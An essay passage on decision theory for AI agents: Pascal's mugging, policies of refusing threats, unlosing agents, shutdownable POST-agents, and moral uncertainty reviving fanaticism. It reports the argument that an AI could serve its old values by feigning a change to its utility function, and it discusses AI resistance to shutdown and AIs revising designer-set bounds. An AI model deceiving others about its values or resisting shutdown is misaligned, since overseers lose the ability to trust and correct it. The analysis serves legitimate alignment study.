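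The suggestion leaves out the threatened loss. Suppose that giving in means losing 1,000 paperclips, and that the stranger has a 10^−12 chance of being able and willing to destroy 10^20. An immune AI would save 1,000 paperclips but lose 100 million in expectation, so by its old function it should not make the change. The same is true of any mugging, because the threat works only if the expected loss from refusing is greater than the loss from giving in. In the infinite universe of the original example, the expected loss from refusing would be infinite.

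Immunity can still be worth having if it changes what muggers do. Miller and colleagues make this argument about blackmail in general. If blackmailers know that an AI will never pay, even when it believes them, they have little reason to threaten it.

### When refusing is the better policy

An agent known to pay gives dishonest people a reason to threaten it. The more of them there are, the less each threat tells the agent about whether anyone will carry it out. Suppose that every mugger demands $5, and that an agent's reputation has these effects over a year:

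| | Agent known to pay | Agent known to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| False threats | 1 million | none |
| Money lost to liars | $5 million | $0 |
| Chance that a real threatener appears | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that a real threatener then does the harm | 1 in 100, despite the payment | certain |
| Overall chance of the harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Each threat made to the paying agent has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. Refusing is the better policy however large the threatened harm, because it saves money and makes the harm ten times less likely. Even an agent with unbounded utility should adopt this policy.

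The result changes if real threateners are more reliable. If they harm only 1 in 10,000 of the agents that pay them, the paying agent's chance of harm falls to 1 in 10 million a year, which is lower than the refusing agent's. Refusing still saves $5 million, so it remains the better policy when the threat is small enough. If the agent values a life at $5 million, the two policies are equally good when about 1.1 million lives are threatened, and paying is far better when a googol are.

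The money lost to liars does not grow with the size of the threat, so fraud alone can justify refusing only threats below some size. Above that size, refusing is better only if it prevents more real attacks than it provokes. To decide whether it does, an agent with unbounded utility would have to compare two tiny probabilities, as it did when it considered whether paying might cause the deaths.

A commitment never to pay also requires the agent to refuse just when it has the best reason to pay, so an ordinary promise may not be enough. Liars have no reason to approach an agent that never pays, so in the example any threat it receives is real, and paying $5 would be an excellent bargain. But if the agent paid, others could learn that muggers who are determined enough get their money.

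Changing the utility function would remove the temptation, but other agents would have to believe the change was real. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would serve its old values better by convincing others it had changed without actually changing. Others would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as code they could inspect. A human fraudster who couldn't inspect the code might keep trying.

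It is also hard to specify what the agent should refuse. Miller and colleagues compare a blackmailer with a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95, and with a negotiator who insists on at least $80 of a shared $100. An AI that refused every demand backed by a bad consequence would miss out on many ordinary deals.

### Wagers that nobody offers

*On expected utility, part 2*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Pascal's mugging adds an adversary, and often an invented probability, to the underlying problem of fanaticism. Commitment deals only with the adversary, so it leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

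Suppose an agent discovers a research project with a 10^−15 chance of saving 10^40 lives. No one invented the project to get the agent's money, so a reputation for refusing would neither deter anyone nor make the project less promising. If the agent's estimates are right and its utility is proportional to lives saved, it loses 10^25 expected lives by refusing. It has no strategic reason to commit in advance to refusing such projects.

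The wagers in the toy model are all of this kind. An agent could adopt a perfect policy against muggers and still let everyone now alive die for a wager it had come up with on its own. A more general policy of refusing all long shots would protect it, but that policy would be a serious mistake by the agent's present rule.

### Avoiding losses without a fixed utility function

An agent might avoid exploitation without a complete utility function to defend. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an "unlosing agent", which starts with incomplete and even circular preferences but also follows a rule against pointless losses. It keeps track of its past choices and settles a conflict between its preferences only when leaving it unsettled would cause such a loss.

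Suppose an agent prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. An agent that simply acted on these preferences would pay for taxis forever. An unlosing agent might travel from San Francisco to San Jose via Oakland, notice that the next ride would complete a circle, and stay there. If it looked ahead, it might never leave San Francisco.

Armstrong thinks a forward-looking version could handle Pascal's mugging. If it expected only a few thousand muggings in its lifetime, it could refuse them all, since it would almost certainly gain nothing by paying. If it expected 3^^^^3 independent muggings, each with a much better than 1 in 3^^^^3 chance of being genuine, it would pay, because some would almost certainly be genuine.

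However, the muggings would not be independent if the main doubt was whether anyone could have such powers at all. If there is a 10^−15 chance that magic exists, then even after a googol muggings, all of them would almost certainly be false. The number of muggings therefore gives the agent much less reason to pay than the calculation suggests.

Another weakness is that an agent can lose money without completing a circle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar, and receives one of the three at random. It pays $1 to swap what it has for the one it prefers, then pays another $1 to swap again. It is still equally likely to end up with A, B or C, but it has lost $2. An unlosing agent has to look ahead and break the circle early to avoid this.

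An unlosing agent could keep refusing or keep paying without breaking its rule against pointless losses. Refusing a few muggers causes no sure loss, and neither does paying on a long shot. According to Armstrong, as the agent faced more varied choices, its preferences would come to resemble a utility function. That function could be bounded or unbounded, depending on how the agent had settled its earlier conflicts.

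Incomplete preferences can also be deliberate. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that they do not resist shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would not pay a mugger who offered only to keep it running longer. But it could still be vulnerable to promises of more utility within the same length of time.

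### How strongly exploitation would push an agent to change

If exploitation were a serious enough threat, developers or the AI itself might remove any defence that violated the axioms of expected utility theory. Bales doubts that the pressure to do so would be that strong, because a violation does no harm unless someone exploits it. The exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. If the violation involved preferences about a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter would need some of the mineral.

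An AI that satisfied the axioms could still be exploited in more familiar ways. A fraudster can deceive an agent with consistent preferences, and an investor who understands the market better can profit at its expense. An exploiter who could not use one method could often use another, so removing every inconsistency is less worthwhile.

Bales adds that an AI could have reasons not to give a successor more consistent preferences than its own. If an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without these cyclic preferences might prefer A to C and pay to get A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for something worse. Similarly, an AI that ignored tiny probabilities would expect a successor that maximized expected value to waste resources on long shots.

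Even an AI that did maximize expected utility might have kept its defence. Bales points out that, without limits on what an agent might value, any behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back need not have circular preferences. They might value an apple at the end more than a carrot at the end, and a carrot in the middle more than a banana in the middle. Similarly, an agent that turned down every mugger could have a utility function that gave great weight to refusing. Predicting how an AI will respond to a mugging therefore requires knowing something about its values.

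Bales expects the pressure to be strongest where exploitation is a real danger, which gives little reason to think an AI would abandon a probability threshold of one in a quadrillion.

### Doubt about the rule itself

The agents in the toy model know what they value. An agent trying to do what is morally best, or what its designers really want, may be unsure whether the value it pursues is bounded. It would then treat bounded utility as one theory among several, and this uncertainty could bring fanaticism back.

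Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the right utility function is the exponential one, with a limit of 1,000 units and c at a billion lives. It gives the remaining 1% to a function that adds one unit for every million lives without limit. The two functions agree closely about small numbers of lives. The agent averages them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right:

0.99 × 1,000(1 − e^(−x/10^9)) + 0.01 × x/10^6

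By this average, saving the eight billion people now alive is worth about 1,070 units. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 1.1 × 10^26 people is worth slightly more, so the agent would let all eight billion die to take that chance. If the agent were certain of the bounded function, it would give up at most a millionth of a life for a chance that small.

Becoming more confident that the unbounded function is wrong barely helps the agent. Even if it gave that function only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, a mugger could overcome this by promising about 10^36 lives.

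Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result that does not depend on how the agent compares units of utility between theories. They assume that the agent and every theory it takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility. They also assume that if every theory ranks A at least as high as B, and one ranks it higher, the agent prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

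u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Suppose an agent is uncertain between several theories of value and ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of their utility functions, with every weight above zero. If payoffs of the relevant kind are good on all the theories and one of the functions is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too. The agent is then fanatical, however little it believes the unbounded theory.

### Ways to keep improbable theories from taking over

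The agent could follow the theory it finds most credible, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. Beckstead and Thomas cite a defence of it. An agent that was 99% sure of a bound would then act as if it were certain. But it would ignore its other theories even when they could break a tie that its favourite left open. Someone who found utilitarianism slightly more credible than egalitarianism, for example, would have no preference between two outcomes with the same total welfare, even if one was more equal.

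Another option is to apply a bound to the value that each theory gives an option, and only then average across the theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines this approach. In Baker's example, an agent gives a moderate moral theory a probability of 99.999% and a fanatical one 0.001%:

| | Value on the moderate theory | Value on the fanatical theory | Plain average | Average with a limit of 100 |
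|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

The bound makes the agent choose the first option, as the moderate theory recommends. But it can also hide large differences that ought to count. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 49%, gives an option a value of 100,000, and another, with a probability of 51%, gives the alternative a value of 10,000. Both values are practically at the bound, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory, although ten times as much is at stake under the other.

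Baker's more serious objection is that the agent should also be unsure whether to apply the bound. If it gives 99% credence to bounding and 1% to the plain average, it could average the verdicts of those two rules as well. In the example, the second option would win again once its value on the fanatical theory rose from a million to about 50 million, assuming that both rules used the same scale. If the agent bounded this new average too, the same doubt would apply to that bound.

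A different method rescales the theories' values to have a similar statistical spread. A theory then can't dominate the decision just by assigning values a trillion times larger. Baker objects that this makes the agent insensitive to stakes, so a theory on which a decision matters enormously may have no more influence than one on which it hardly matters.

The agent might also exclude theories that it knows are false, even if it gives them a small probability. This could work against a stranger who claims to have magic powers. Baker thinks it works less well against moral theories, because for any theory there is another that agrees with all its verdicts but raises the stakes. Evidence about which acts are right cannot distinguish the two, so the agent may not know that the higher-stakes version is false.

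*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the decision as a negotiation between parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory. It finds that this seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism than averaging, but tentatively concludes that averaging is better overall. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins) proposes that agents ask how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory gives it. This could stop an improbable theory from dominating the decision, but only if those desires had a limit.

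The regress stops if there is no further rule for how an agent should act when it is unsure of its decision rule. Baker describes this as a hard externalist view of decision theory. On this view, if a bounded rule is correct, an agent should follow it even if it doubts the rule. This does not help an uncertain agent decide which rule is correct, but it shows that doubt alone does not commit the agent to averaging.

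If designers make a bound part of the standard by which an AI judges every change, the AI has no reason to remove or raise it, even if they set it too low. If they instead let the AI treat the bound as a theory that might be wrong, it can correct their mistake, but even a small doubt about the bound may expose the AI to the mugger again.
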